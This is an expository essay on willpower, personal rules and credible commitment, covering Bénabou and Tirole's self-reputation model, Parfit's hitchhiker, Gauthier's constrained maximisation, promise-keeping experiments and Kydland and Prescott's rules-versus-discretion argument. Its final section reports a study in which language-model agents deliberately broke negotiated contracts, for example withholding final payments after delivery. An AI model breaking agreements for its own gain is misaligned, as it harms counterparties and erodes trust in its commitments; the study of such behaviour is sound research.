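People sometimes act just to get good news. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment in which Quattrone and Tversky asked people to keep a hand in very cold water. People who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, and people who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner. Neither choice could improve their heart, so they seem to have confused a sign of health with a cause of it. Some willpower may rest on the same confusion.

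Today's choice provides evidence, and if a later self sees that evidence and acts on it, the choice also helps cause the later action. If refusing a cigarette on Monday makes the smoker more confident on Tuesday, and that confidence makes her more willing to try again, then Monday's refusal helps cause Tuesday's attempt.

But a later self that knows its own preferences may have no use for the evidence. In the last round of the 6-or-10 example, the agent compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6, whatever it did before. In the round before that, it can foresee that waiting won't change its last choice, so it takes the 6 then too. An agent that knows both its β and the number of rounds therefore cannot get the total of 10 for waiting twice.

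One way out is to assume that there is no last round. Each self could then wait if every earlier self had waited, and after the first lapse all later selves would take the 6. Bénabou and Tirole object that this assumption allows so many patterns of behaviour that it predicts little. They also find the threat to stop waiting for good weak, because after a lapse the next self would do better to forgive it and start again. They assume instead that people don't know how strong their own will is.

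### Experiments on bundling and self-prediction

Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether people treat today's choice as a precedent. In one version, as Bénabou and Tirole describe it, the experimenters first found two sums of money for each participant, who preferred the smaller one today but the larger one when both were delayed by ten days. They then offered each participant the same choice under different conditions.

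| Condition | Share who switched to waiting |
| --- | --- |
| She will face the choice five times and can choose freely each time | 33% |
| The same, with a reminder that today's choice is the best sign of later ones | 46% |
| One choice settles all five rounds | 84% |

The 33% figure is the most relevant to personal rules because only the participants' own expectations linked the five choices. Some of it may be noise, as with the choices between gambles. The reminder's effect fits Ainslie's theory but was not statistically significant.

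The 84% is evidence about how people discount, not about self-prediction, because the experimenters linked the choices for the participants. Ainslie and Monterosso found the same effect in eight rats, which presumably don't have personal rules. The rats chose between some sugar water immediately and more of it three seconds later, and all eight were more willing to wait when one choice settled three trials in a row.

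People may also pay less attention to precedents than the theory requires. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) had 200 adults do a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Before the first session, participants expected that doing it would barely change their forecasts for the second. But nobody had asked them to exercise self-control, so they may not have seen the first session as a test of it.

### How a lapse becomes bad news

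Bénabou and Tirole's explanation starts from imperfect memory. People find it hard to recall how strong a craving felt, and they have reasons to remember it in a way that flatters them. They remember their actions more reliably, so they judge their willpower by what they did.

Suppose a smoker faces the same situation on two days. Each morning she can smoke, which is worth 3, or try to go without. If she tries, a craving comes in the afternoon. Giving in then is worth 4, because even a morning without smoking does some good. Holding out is worth 10 but takes an effort of 2, which leaves 8.

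Temptation changes how she weighs these numbers. In the morning, the immediate cigarette counts double, as 6. In the afternoon, the effort counts as 2 if she is strong-willed, but as 2/0.3 = 6.67 if she is weak-willed, with a β of 0.3. She finds out which type she is when the craving comes, but by the next day she can no longer remember how it felt.

On the second day, the smoker has no later attempt to protect. Holding out gains her 6 compared with giving in, so she holds out if she is strong-willed and gives in if she is weak-willed. In the morning, she doesn't know which type she is. If she thinks she is strong-willed with probability ρ, trying is worth 8ρ + 4(1 − ρ) to her. She tries if this is at least 6, which requires ρ ≥ ½.

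A weak-willed smoker has a reason to hold out on the first day. If she gives in and remembers it, she will conclude that she is weak-willed, won't try on the second day and will get 3 instead of 4. Holding out today seems 0.67 worse than giving in, but it can gain her 1 tomorrow.

If the weak-willed smoker's confidence is at least ½, she always holds out on the first day. When it is lower, always holding out would not help her, because both types would succeed every time. A success would then leave her confidence unchanged, and she would still be too unsure to try again. In Bénabou and Tirole's solution, she instead holds out just often enough for a success to raise her confidence to ½.

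| Confidence at the start | Weak-willed smoker on day 1 | Confidence after a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Doesn't try | No success to learn from |
| 20% | Holds out 25% of the time | 50% |
| 40% | Holds out 67% of the time | 50% |
| 60% | Always holds out | 60% |

Self-control therefore rises with self-confidence, even though the smoker's preferences are the same in every row. If her confidence is below one-sixth, she doesn't try on either day.

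The smoker's self-control also depends on whether she will remember a lapse. If the chance that she will remember is below two-thirds, a lapse lowers tomorrow's expected value by less than 0.67, so the weak-willed smoker always gives in. Bénabou and Tirole use the role of memory to explain why people keep their rent money in a separate envelope. They can still spend the money, but they are less likely to forget that they took it. A diary can help too, although someone who has lapsed would rather not write it down. If inventing a convincing entry takes enough effort, she will leave the page blank, and her later self can infer from the blank page that she lapsed.

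### When outside control reduces self-trust

Suppose someone else prevents the smoker from smoking on the first day. She learns nothing about her own willpower, so if her confidence was 40%, it stays at 40%, and she doesn't try on the second day. If she had been free to smoke, she would have had an 80% chance of holding out on the first day and a 53% chance of trying again on the second.

If we value both days as she would without temptation, the enforced day leaves her better off when her confidence is below one-third and worse off when it is between one-third and one-half. Above one-half it makes no difference, because she would have resisted temptation anyway. Bénabou and Tirole find the same pattern in their general model. They add that someone who has missed the chance to build self-trust will look for outside control later, and that expecting such control weakens self-discipline now,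 because it makes a good reputation with oneself less useful.

Much of the support they cite comes from psychologists' observations of children whose parents control them tightly. The trial with smokers in the Philippines is evidence against their view, since the offer of a deposit contract still seemed to help people six months after the contracts had ended. But those smokers could stop making deposits or fail the test, so they may have learned something about themselves by succeeding. Only a commitment device that leaves a way out can build self-trust in this way.

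### Rules that allow no exceptions

Suppose that on one day in five, holding out takes an effort of 7 instead of 2, perhaps because the smoker has just lost a relative. Even by her earlier self's standards, holding out isn't worth it on such a day, because it gains only 6. But if she gives in, she may later wonder whether the reason was the hard day or weak will.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a strong-willed person always holds out on ordinary days and a weak-willed person always gives in on hard ones. Four patterns remain possible, because the strong-willed person may hold out or give in on hard days, and the weak-willed person may do either on ordinary days.

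| Pattern | Strong-willed, on a hard day | Weak-willed, on an ordinary day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible pattern is best here. A bright line gets the weak-willed smoker through ordinary days, but it makes the strong-willed smoker hold out when she shouldn't. The compulsive pattern has the same drawback without the benefit.

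A strong-willed smoker can end up in either of the last two patterns because of what she would lose by lapsing. Trying tomorrow is worth 8 to her on an ordinary day and 4 on a hard one, or 7.2 on average, while not trying is worth 3. If a lapse today would convince her that she is weak-willed and stop her from trying tomorrow, giving in would gain her 1 today but lose her 4.2 tomorrow, so she holds out. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be in this position, seeming to give the future too much weight because they are afraid of giving it too little.

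An experiment by Kivetz and Simonson suggests that some people know their rules are too strict. Before a prize draw, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage over an equal or larger amount of cash. Only 8% chose a grocery credit over cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as rent. They were committing themselves to enjoying something, much as other people commit themselves to saving.

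Ainslie and Monterosso give another reason why rules become too strict. A person can follow a rule reliably only if she can tell whether she has broken it, so rules tend to cover things that are easy to count. Someone can easily check whether she saved money this week, but not whether she was good company. A person who relies heavily on rules may therefore do well at what she can count and neglect the rest.

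### When selves don't trust each other

Reputation can also matter between an agent's selves within a single day. *Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) models a "day" self that makes commitments and a "night" self that has to carry them out. According to the LessWrong post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, the night self keeps these commitments to build a reputation, because the two selves meet repeatedly.

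For example, suppose the day self finishes its work early and leaves the evening free if it trusts the night self to go to bed on time. The free evening is worth 3 to the night self, and staying up late would add 1. If staying up late tonight means no free evening tomorrow, the night self should go to bed on time as long as it cares about tomorrow evening at least a third as much as tonight. According to the post, the model treats the night self as the same player every night. A night self that cared only about tonight would have no reason to protect its reputation.

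The post is mainly about agents whose selves all want the same thing but still do badly. For example, each day's self chooses a reward of 0, 1 or 2, and all the selves want the highest total, with each day counting 0.9 times as much as the day before. Each self chooses 1 because it believes that any other choice would make all later selves choose 0 forever. Choosing 1 every day gives a total of 10, while switching to 2 would give only 2. No self can gain by changing its choice alone, even though choosing 2 every day would give 20.

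This trap depends on an empty threat. If one self did choose 2, the next would have no reason to choose 0, since that would hurt the goal they share. Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent would avoid the trap because it chooses well after every possible history, including those it doesn't expect. The post acknowledges the problem and suggests, without proving it, that an agent's identity could make the threat believable, for instance if the agent sees itself as someone who can't be trusted.

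In a more realistic example from the post, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working, but he stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work well tomorrow even if he rested. He may be wrong, and one early night could be enough to show him, but he won't find out as long as he never goes to bed early. The smoker with a confidence of 10% has the same problem, because she never tries, so she never learns whether she could hold out. Neither trap depends on a threat.

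Dean also predicts his own future behaviour rather than deciding it, which may seem evasive. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, describes a man who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as though he had no control over it. Some philosophers argue that deliberation leaves no room for prediction. If you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to do either. White accepts this, but only for the choice you are making now. If you expect to say something cruel to your mother on the phone, you may be right not to call her, even though you could call and be kind.

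White does set a limit, which is that people shouldn't use an expected failing as an opportunity to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were stronger or better. By this standard, Dean may plan around his unreliability, but he shouldn't use it as an excuse for a late night he wanted anyway.

### The person as a team

The LessWrong post suggests that people rarely reason about their reputation with themselves. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety is part of who she is, and she expects her later selves to feel the same. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* develops a related idea from team reasoning, in which members of a group ask "What should we do?" and then do their part. The present self can likewise ask what the whole person should do.

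Gold's example is Jo, who can study or rest on each of the two days before an exam. A day of study feels like −3 and a day of rest like 0, and each day of study adds 5 to the value of exam day. Jo's self on each day counts its own experience double. Her second-day self therefore prefers to rest whatever she did the day before, and her first-day self, who can foresee this, rests too. They both get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had studied. A self that reasons for the whole person adds up the three days without giving extra weight to its own. Each day of study then gains 5 − 3 = 2, so it studies.

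In this version, the team-minded self would study today even if it expected to rest tomorrow. Gold finds that implausible, because people don't usually start a demanding plan unless they expect to continue. She therefore changes the exam so that Jo passes, and gains 10, only if she studies on both days. Studying on both days is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 to the whole person, studying on one day is worth −3, and studying on neither is worth 0. If the chance that tomorrow's self will also reason for the whole person is p, studying today is worth 4p − 3(1 − p), which is above 0 if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

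With this exam, however, Jo needs team reasoning only if her selves are quite selfish. Suppose she studied on the first day and her second-day self counts its own experience double. That self values studying at 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 and resting at −3, so it studies even without team reasoning. The problem returns if each self cares only about its own day.

In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) gives intentions a different role than Holton does. In Gold's theory, an intention is a plan that one self works out and later selves remember. A later self that sees itself as part of the whole person can follow the plan without repeating the reasoning, and remembering the plan may help it see itself that way.

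In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a self cooperates because a lapse would damage something it already cares about, whereas in Gold's it cooperates because it has changed its view of whose interests count. On Gold's account, an exception that is good for the whole person fits the team's plan, so it is not a lapse. However, the present self's own goals don't give it a reason to take this view. Gold accepts that reasoning about the best means to an end can't settle the matter, because the present self and the whole person have different ends. But people can be more or less inclined to take the wider view. Psychologists have found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient, and that weakening this feeling makes them less patient.

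### What an exception costs

Suppose the smoker gives in on a hard day. If she can confirm afterwards that the day was hard, she learns nothing from the lapse, because either type would have given in. If she can't, she has to consider that she may have been weak on an ordinary day. A strong-willed smoker who makes exceptions gives in on one day in five. Suppose a weak-willed one gives in every day. By Bayes' rule, an unconfirmed exception lowers her confidence that she is strong-willed from ρ to 0.2ρ / (0.2ρ + 1 − ρ). Because some days are hard, she now needs at least 62.5% confidence to try again.

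| Confidence before | After an exception she can confirm | After one she can't confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70%, tries again | 32%, stops trying |
| 80% | 80%, tries again | 44%, stops trying |
| 90% | 90%, tries again | 64%, tries again |

An unconfirmed exception breaks even at a confidence of about 89%. Below that, a strong-willed smoker must choose between holding out when she shouldn't and losing the trust that keeps her rule going. Bénabou and Tirole find that when people can't check their excuses later, the flexible pattern breaks down. Weak-willed people then give in more often, and strong-willed people become more compulsive.

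A person can make exceptions less damaging to her trust in herself by deciding on them in advance and tying them to events that she can't easily arrange or convince herself have happened. "I run every day unless there is a storm warning" protects that trust better than "unless I'm exhausted". But exhaustion may be the better reason to rest, so the first rule may make her run on days when she shouldn't.

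She may also be tempted not to notice a lapse. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to a country that has threatened war over some event that then happens. The country can avoid both fighting and losing credibility by seeming not to notice. In much the same way, people who say they eat very little can gain weight by overlooking their lapses. This protects a dieter's confidence for a while, but the rule no longer controls what she eats.

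If she can't overlook or explain a lapse, she can limit the damage by deciding that her rule never covered that situation. She might conclude that she can't stop once she has started on the doughnuts. This protects her trust in herself elsewhere, but she now expects only failure around doughnuts. Bénabou and Tirole call such areas "lapse districts", a term they take from Ainslie. The opposite approach is to adopt a single broad rule, such as "I always stick to my choices", so that any lapse threatens her trust in herself everywhere. That strengthens self-control but also makes compulsion more likely.

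Ainslie and Monterosso think some people's rules are so strict that these people benefit from breaking them now and then. If an alcoholic is rigid and joyless when sober, her occasional binges may give her experiences that her rules exclude, and even her long-range interests may favour alternating between sobriety and binges over staying sober permanently. A rule with a few well-chosen exceptions would presumably serve her better, but she may not trust herself enough to allow any.

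A person facing a penalty knows in advance how much she will lose by making an exception, whereas the loss from breaking a personal rule depends on how her later self interprets what she did. The television viewer whose friend drops by loses slightly more than 3, and the same penalty works just as well the next day. But a personal rule doesn't require a bank, a friend or an app, and each time she keeps it when she could have broken it, she may have more reason to trust herself with the next one.

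## Being predictable to other agents

A person who keeps her personal rules can trust herself with harder plans. Some people will also deal with her only if they can count on what she will do later. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect her to carry it out. If she can make credible commitments, she can make deals that are closed to someone who always does what they prefer at the time.

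### The hitchhiker

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward if she takes him home, but he can't pay her until they arrive. He never does anything that he expects to be worse for him, and he can't lie without blushing or sounding false. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he already knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

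The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can read the hitchhiker perfectly, but the argument also works if she makes mistakes. Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to the hitchhiker and paying costs him 100. The driver correctly reads whether he will pay with probability r, and takes him only if she thinks he will. If he is disposed to pay, he gains 900 whenever she reads him correctly, for an average of 900r. If he is disposed not to pay, he gets a free ride whenever she misreads him, for an average of 1,000(1 − r). He therefore does better being disposed to pay when r is above 1,000/1,900, or about 53%.

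| Driver's accuracy | Disposed to pay | Disposed not to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450 | 500 |
| 60% | 540 | 400 |
| 70% | 630 | 300 |
| 99% | 891 | 10 |

The driver only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss. Published versions of the problem assume much higher accuracy, such as 99% in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) or 70% in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). But the required accuracy rises with the price, to 67% at a price of 500 and 91% at 900, because an honest hitchhiker gains little from a rescue that costs almost as much as it is worth.

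A naive hitchhiker could fool a driver who only detects lies. At the roadside, he sincerely plans to pay because that plan looks best, but he changes his mind once he is home. The driver therefore has to judge what he will do, perhaps from how he has treated other people, as well as whether he means what he says.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier based a theory of morality on cases like this. He contrasted two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves it best at each point. A constrained maximiser keeps its agreements with agents it expects to do the same, provided that the agreement leaves it better off than having none. Gauthier called people translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

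Whether constraint is worthwhile then depends on which kinds of agent are around. Suppose each side gets 2 if both keep a deal and 1 if there is no deal, and if one side breaks a deal, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and make a deal 80% of the time, and that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind 20% of the time and gets 0 when it does.

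| Share of constrained maximisers | A constrained maximiser gets | A straightforward maximiser gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.32 |

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers once they make up more than a third of the population. If they are worse at telling the two types apart, they may never do better. For example, if they recognised each other only 60% of the time and mistook straightforward maximisers for constrained ones 30% of the time, straightforward maximisers would do better in any mixed population. Honesty gives an agent no material advantage among people who can't tell it from pretence.

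Gauthier concluded that keeping the agreement is itself rational, as he did with the toxin, and his critics again reply that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. Parfit himself took this view. *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams, 1989) explains that Parfit thought people disposed never to deny themselves anything often do worse as a result, but that this doesn't refute the theory that each person should do what is best for himself. Someone who accepts that theory can try to become a person who pays drivers and still think it irrational to pay when the time comes.

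The driver only wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay, so it doesn't matter to her which side is right. It matters to the hitchhiker because it determines how he can become someone who pays. If Gauthier is right, he can do so by reasoning, but if Parfit is right, he needs something else, such as a strong conscience, a habit of honesty or a contract that a court will enforce. Wanting a bad argument to be good won't help him, because he may see through it when he gets home, and a perceptive driver will allow for that.

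*Functional Decision Theory* argues that paying the driver is rational. It proposes that an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the driver's prediction. It also points out that some people, oddly, judge two similar cases differently. Suppose you see two open boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. Someone who predicts people well put the million there only because she expected you to leave the $1,000. Most philosophers who discuss this case think you should take both boxes. But leaving the $1,000 has the same structure as paying the driver $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000, which some of the same people find reasonable.

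One explanation is that the hitchhiker owes the driver the money because he made a promise and she relied on it, whereas nobody owes the predictor anything. Much of the intuitive support for paying may therefore come from morality. If so, that support is weak evidence for Gauthier's claim about rational self-interest. Morality may also explain why so many people have the useful disposition without having followed any of these arguments.

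### Promises that nobody can enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested how far people trust and keep promises when breaking them has no penalty. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who didn't know who their partners were and played only once. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and leave the decision to B. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10, and gave A $12 unless the die came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

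A selfish B keeps the $14, and an A who expects this stays out. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message.

| | No message | Message from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes in | 56% | 74% |
| B rolls | 44% | 67% |
| Both in the same pair | 20% | 50% |

A had less to gain from trusting B when staying out paid each of them $7, but messages from B to A still raised the share of pairs who cooperated from 8% to 31%. Messages from A to B had no clear effect.

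What B wrote mattered too. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. Some of this difference probably arose because Bs who already meant to roll had good reason to promise. The cause hardly matters to A, since going in was worth about $7.90 on average after a promise and $3.30 without one. A promise was good evidence of what B would do, even though any B could write one.

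The Bs who kept their promises gave up money to do so. In the $5 version, 92% of the As who received a promise went in, so a B who had promised could expect about $9.60 by rolling and about $13.25 by taking the $14. Unlike Parfit's driver, A could not read B's face and had only a written message to go on.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion. On this account, B feels guilty in proportion to how much he thinks he is letting A down. Rolling costs B $4. Suppose his guilt from not rolling feels like losing half of what he thinks A expected to get. If he thinks A was 90% sure he would roll, he thinks A expected $9, so not rolling would feel like losing $4.50, and he rolls. If he thinks A was only 50% sure, it would feel like losing $2.50, and he keeps the money. A promise can then bind B by raising what he thinks A expects. In line with this, Bs who rolled had higher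 estimates of how much As expected it than Bs who didn't roll. But people may also assume that others can guess what they will do, which would produce the same pattern without any guilt.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs before chance gave one member of each pair the same decision that B had faced, with euros in place of dollars. He then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had told their new partner, but the partners didn't know whether they had a new decider. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same treatment either way.

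Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time when they still faced the same person, but only 54% of the time when they faced someone to whom another student had made the promise. Their estimates of what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases. Deciders who had kept their partner but promised nothing rolled 52% of the time. People seem to care about keeping their own word to the person they gave it to, beyond any wish to avoid disappointing others. Later experimenters found that expectations do matter when the promise is one's own, which Vanberg's design doesn't rule out.

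*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of the experiment in which not even the experimenters could link choices to people. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so the students were probably not trying to impress the experimenters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg allowed only a bare, prewritten promise, and people behaved much as they had without messages. A promise may have little effect unless the person making it words it herself.

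### Threats and bad bargains

Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people don't want to be sued, but that the right to be sued gives them the power to make a promise. Few people would lend money to someone no court could force to repay it. A legal penalty makes a person's later choice predictable, even to strangers who know nothing about her character.

Schelling also saw that threats need the same kind of credibility as promises. Keeping a promise means taking a loss after it has worked, as when the hitchhiker has to pay once the driver has done her part, whereas a threat brings a loss to the person who makes it only if it fails and he carries it out. Suppose an extortionist demands 100 from a shopkeeper and threatens to smash his windows. Smashing them would cost the shopkeeper 300 and take effort and risk that the extortionist values at 50. If the shopkeeper refuses,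 an extortionist who decides afresh has no reason to go ahead, so the threat is empty. An extortionist known to carry out his threats can collect the 100 without smashing anything. He must also credibly promise to leave the windows alone if the shopkeeper pays, because otherwise the shopkeeper has no reason to pay.

Being predictable can make an agent a target for threats. Suppose the extortionist always carries out his threats, and that he gains 100 when the shopkeeper yields and loses 50 when the shopkeeper refuses. He then gains on average by making a threat if the probability that the shopkeeper will yield is above one-third. Others will threaten the shopkeeper if they know that he weighs each threat on its merits and prefers losing 100 to losing 300, but they will leave him alone if they know that he never pays.

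As with the hitchhiker, the best disposition depends on how well others can read it. Suppose the extortionist reads the shopkeeper correctly with probability r and threatens only people he expects to yield. A shopkeeper who would yield loses 100r on average, and one who would refuse loses 300(1 − r).

| Extortionist's accuracy | Average loss if the shopkeeper would yield | Average loss if he would refuse |
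| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60 | 120 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 90 | 30 |

Refusing is the better disposition only above 75%, compared with 53% for the hitchhiker, because a defiant shopkeeper loses so much when he is misjudged. A person who can't make her defiance visible may do better to give in.

McClennen's resolute chooser could adopt a plan to refuse and keep to it. Under Gauthier's test, the shopkeeper can drop the plan as soon as a threat arrives, because he loses 300 by refusing and would have paid 100 without the plan. An extortionist who can predict him well will foresee this. Gauthier's test, which supports paying the driver, therefore gives little protection against threats.

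An agent that reliably keeps its promises also has to be careful about which ones it makes. If the hitchhiker will honour any promise that leaves him better off than dying in the desert, and the driver can see this, she can charge him 990 instead of 100, leaving him with 10. If she knew that he would never pay more than 300, she would do better to ask for 300 than to drive on, as long as the trip costs her less than that, and he would keep 700. But the driver could also set a limit, and each might then try to commit before the other.

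### Governments that choose afresh each year

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy every year than by following a rule. This can happen even if the government wants what its citizens want, never changes its goals and understands the economy, because citizens act on what they expect it to do.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect their houses with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build. If the government could commit to leaving houses there unprotected, nobody would build, and it would never have to follow through. Patents involve a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

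In Strotz's framework, a plan fails because the agent's preferences shift. Kydland and Prescott's government and the hitchhiker, by contrast, keep the same preferences throughout. In both cases, someone else predicts the agent's later choice and acts on that prediction, so the choice affects what the other person does. Once that person has acted, an agent that considers only what it can still change will ignore this effect.

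Inflation is their best-known case. Firms and workers set wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people and unemployment drops. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) uses a simple version in which unemployment is

u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

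Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and α measures how strongly surprises affect hiring. The government wants to minimise

½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ²

where ku* is the unemployment rate it would like, which is below the normal one, and γ is the weight it puts on inflation. Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, the government would like 3%, and α and γ are both 1.

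| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government keeps to zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2 |
| It surprises people once | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |
| It chooses afresh, and people expect this | 2% | 2% | 5% | 4 |

If people expect zero inflation, the government's best choice is to create 1%. If they expect 1%, its best choice is 1.5%, and so on until they expect 2% and get 2%. At that point, more inflation would do as much harm as the lower unemployment would do good. In general, inflation settles at α(1 − k)u*/γ. Unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices, so the freedom to respond each year has made things worse. A government that cares more about unemployment does even worse, since if γ were 0.5, inflation would be 4% and unemployment would still be 5%.

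Taxes on savings are a more extreme case. Once people have saved, taxing their savings can no longer discourage them from saving, whereas taxing wages still discourages work. A government that needs a lot of money will therefore take all the savings before it taxes wages. People who foresee this save nothing, so the government has to raise all the money by taxing wages. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might even want a constitution that stops them from seizing the wealth of the rich, because the rich would then invest more and wages would rise.

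Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting an investment tax credit. The government chose the best policy for how firms were behaving, firms changed their behaviour in response, and the government chose again. In one run, the first two rounds improved the economy, but the final policy was clearly worse than never adjusting the credit. In another, each round made the economy fluctuate more. The models were stylised, and Kydland and Prescott described them as far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

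Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggested a two-year delay before changes take effect. The delay works much as it does for a saver, because policymakers can no longer use a new policy to exploit expectations that people have already acted on. It also prevents a quick response to an unforeseen shock, but Kydland and Prescott allowed for exceptions in emergencies. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the best solution in theory is a rule that specifies a response to every shock. The Academy adds that real rules have to be simple, and that a simple one such as a fixed exchange rate can cause such large swings in output that full discretion would be better.

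In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed a compromise in which the government hands the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker with a γ of 2 would produce inflation of 1% and lower the public's loss from 4 to 2.5 without any rule. The banker remains free to respond to shocks, but will do less to protect jobs than the public wants.

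From the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and other countries drew on this research to make their central banks more independent. Early comparisons between countries linked independence to lower inflation without higher average unemployment, as the theory predicts. These comparisons can't easily separate the effect of an independent bank from the effect of the public's dislike of inflation, which also leads people to support an independent bank.

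### Contracts between AI agents

A language model can negotiate a contract in plain words and then carry it out over many steps, so it faces the hitchhiker's choice repeatedly. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played a caterer and a customer. The two negotiated prices, payments and deliveries for an 11-week period that alternated between payment weeks and delivery weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and some supplies never arrived.

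The models reached an agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 85% of these contracts would leave both sides better off if both kept them. When there was little uncertainty, some of the contracts were nearly as good as possible. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. The models rarely specified what would happen if a delivery fell short, for example, that the caterer could make it up with the next delivery. They added such clauses when Sajja and colleagues prompted them to, but this made the contracts hardly any more reliable.

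To test whether the models kept their agreements, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 prepared contracts and programmed partners. One type of partner kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with it. When the models played the caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program designed to comply fell short in 3% of games because of bad luck. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 366 units on average, compared with 344 for the complying program.

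The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. But the models were told only to maximise their own payoff, and their partners could neither see their plans nor refuse the contract. A straightforward maximiser would withhold the last payment in those circumstances. When the models were told not to break the contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%, and the models earned less. Vanberg's students often kept their word without any such instruction, although their task was too different for a direct comparison.

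Sajja and colleagues also proved when a resolute agent should keep a contract even without courts or future dealings. Suppose a contract between a caterer and a customer is worth 10 to each if both keep it, and each gets 0 if they don't sign. If the caterer takes the money and delivers nothing, it gets 15 and the customer loses 5. The customer can see the caterer's plan before signing, so if the caterer plans to cheat, the customer refuses and the caterer gets 0. If the caterer plans to comply, the customer signs and the caterer gets 10. Complying is therefore the best plan, and a resolute caterer keeps to it even though it could get 15 by cheating once the customer has signed.

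The proof requires that cheating would leave the customer worse off than no deal. Suppose the caterer can skimp a little, which gives it 12 and still leaves the customer with 4. The customer predicts this and signs anyway, because 4 is better than 0. The caterer's best plan is then to skimp, and its resolve gives it no reason to do otherwise. Being predictable makes an agent honest only to the extent that others would refuse to deal with it if it were dishonest.

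The caterer also has to consider that the customer might cheat. Suppose that if the customer cheats and the caterer stops delivering, both end up with 0, but if the caterer keeps delivering, the customer gets 15 and the caterer loses 5.

| The caterer's visible plan | The customer's best response | The caterer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply whatever the customer does | Sign and cheat | −5 |
| Comply only if the customer does | Sign and comply | 10 |
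| Cheat whatever the customer does | Refuse | 0 |

An agent gets the full benefit of a deal if it keeps its word only to those who keep theirs, whereas keeping its word unconditionally invites others to exploit it. Sajja and colleagues liken their resolute agent to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which also restrains itself only towards others who do the same.

Conditional compliance works less well near the end of a contract, when the injured side has little left to withhold. In one of the prepared contracts, the customer owed $180 in total but only $6 in the final week, after the last delivery. A caterer who foresaw that the customer would not pay the last $6 would probably still sign, and could do nothing about it afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol typically committed this kind of breach.

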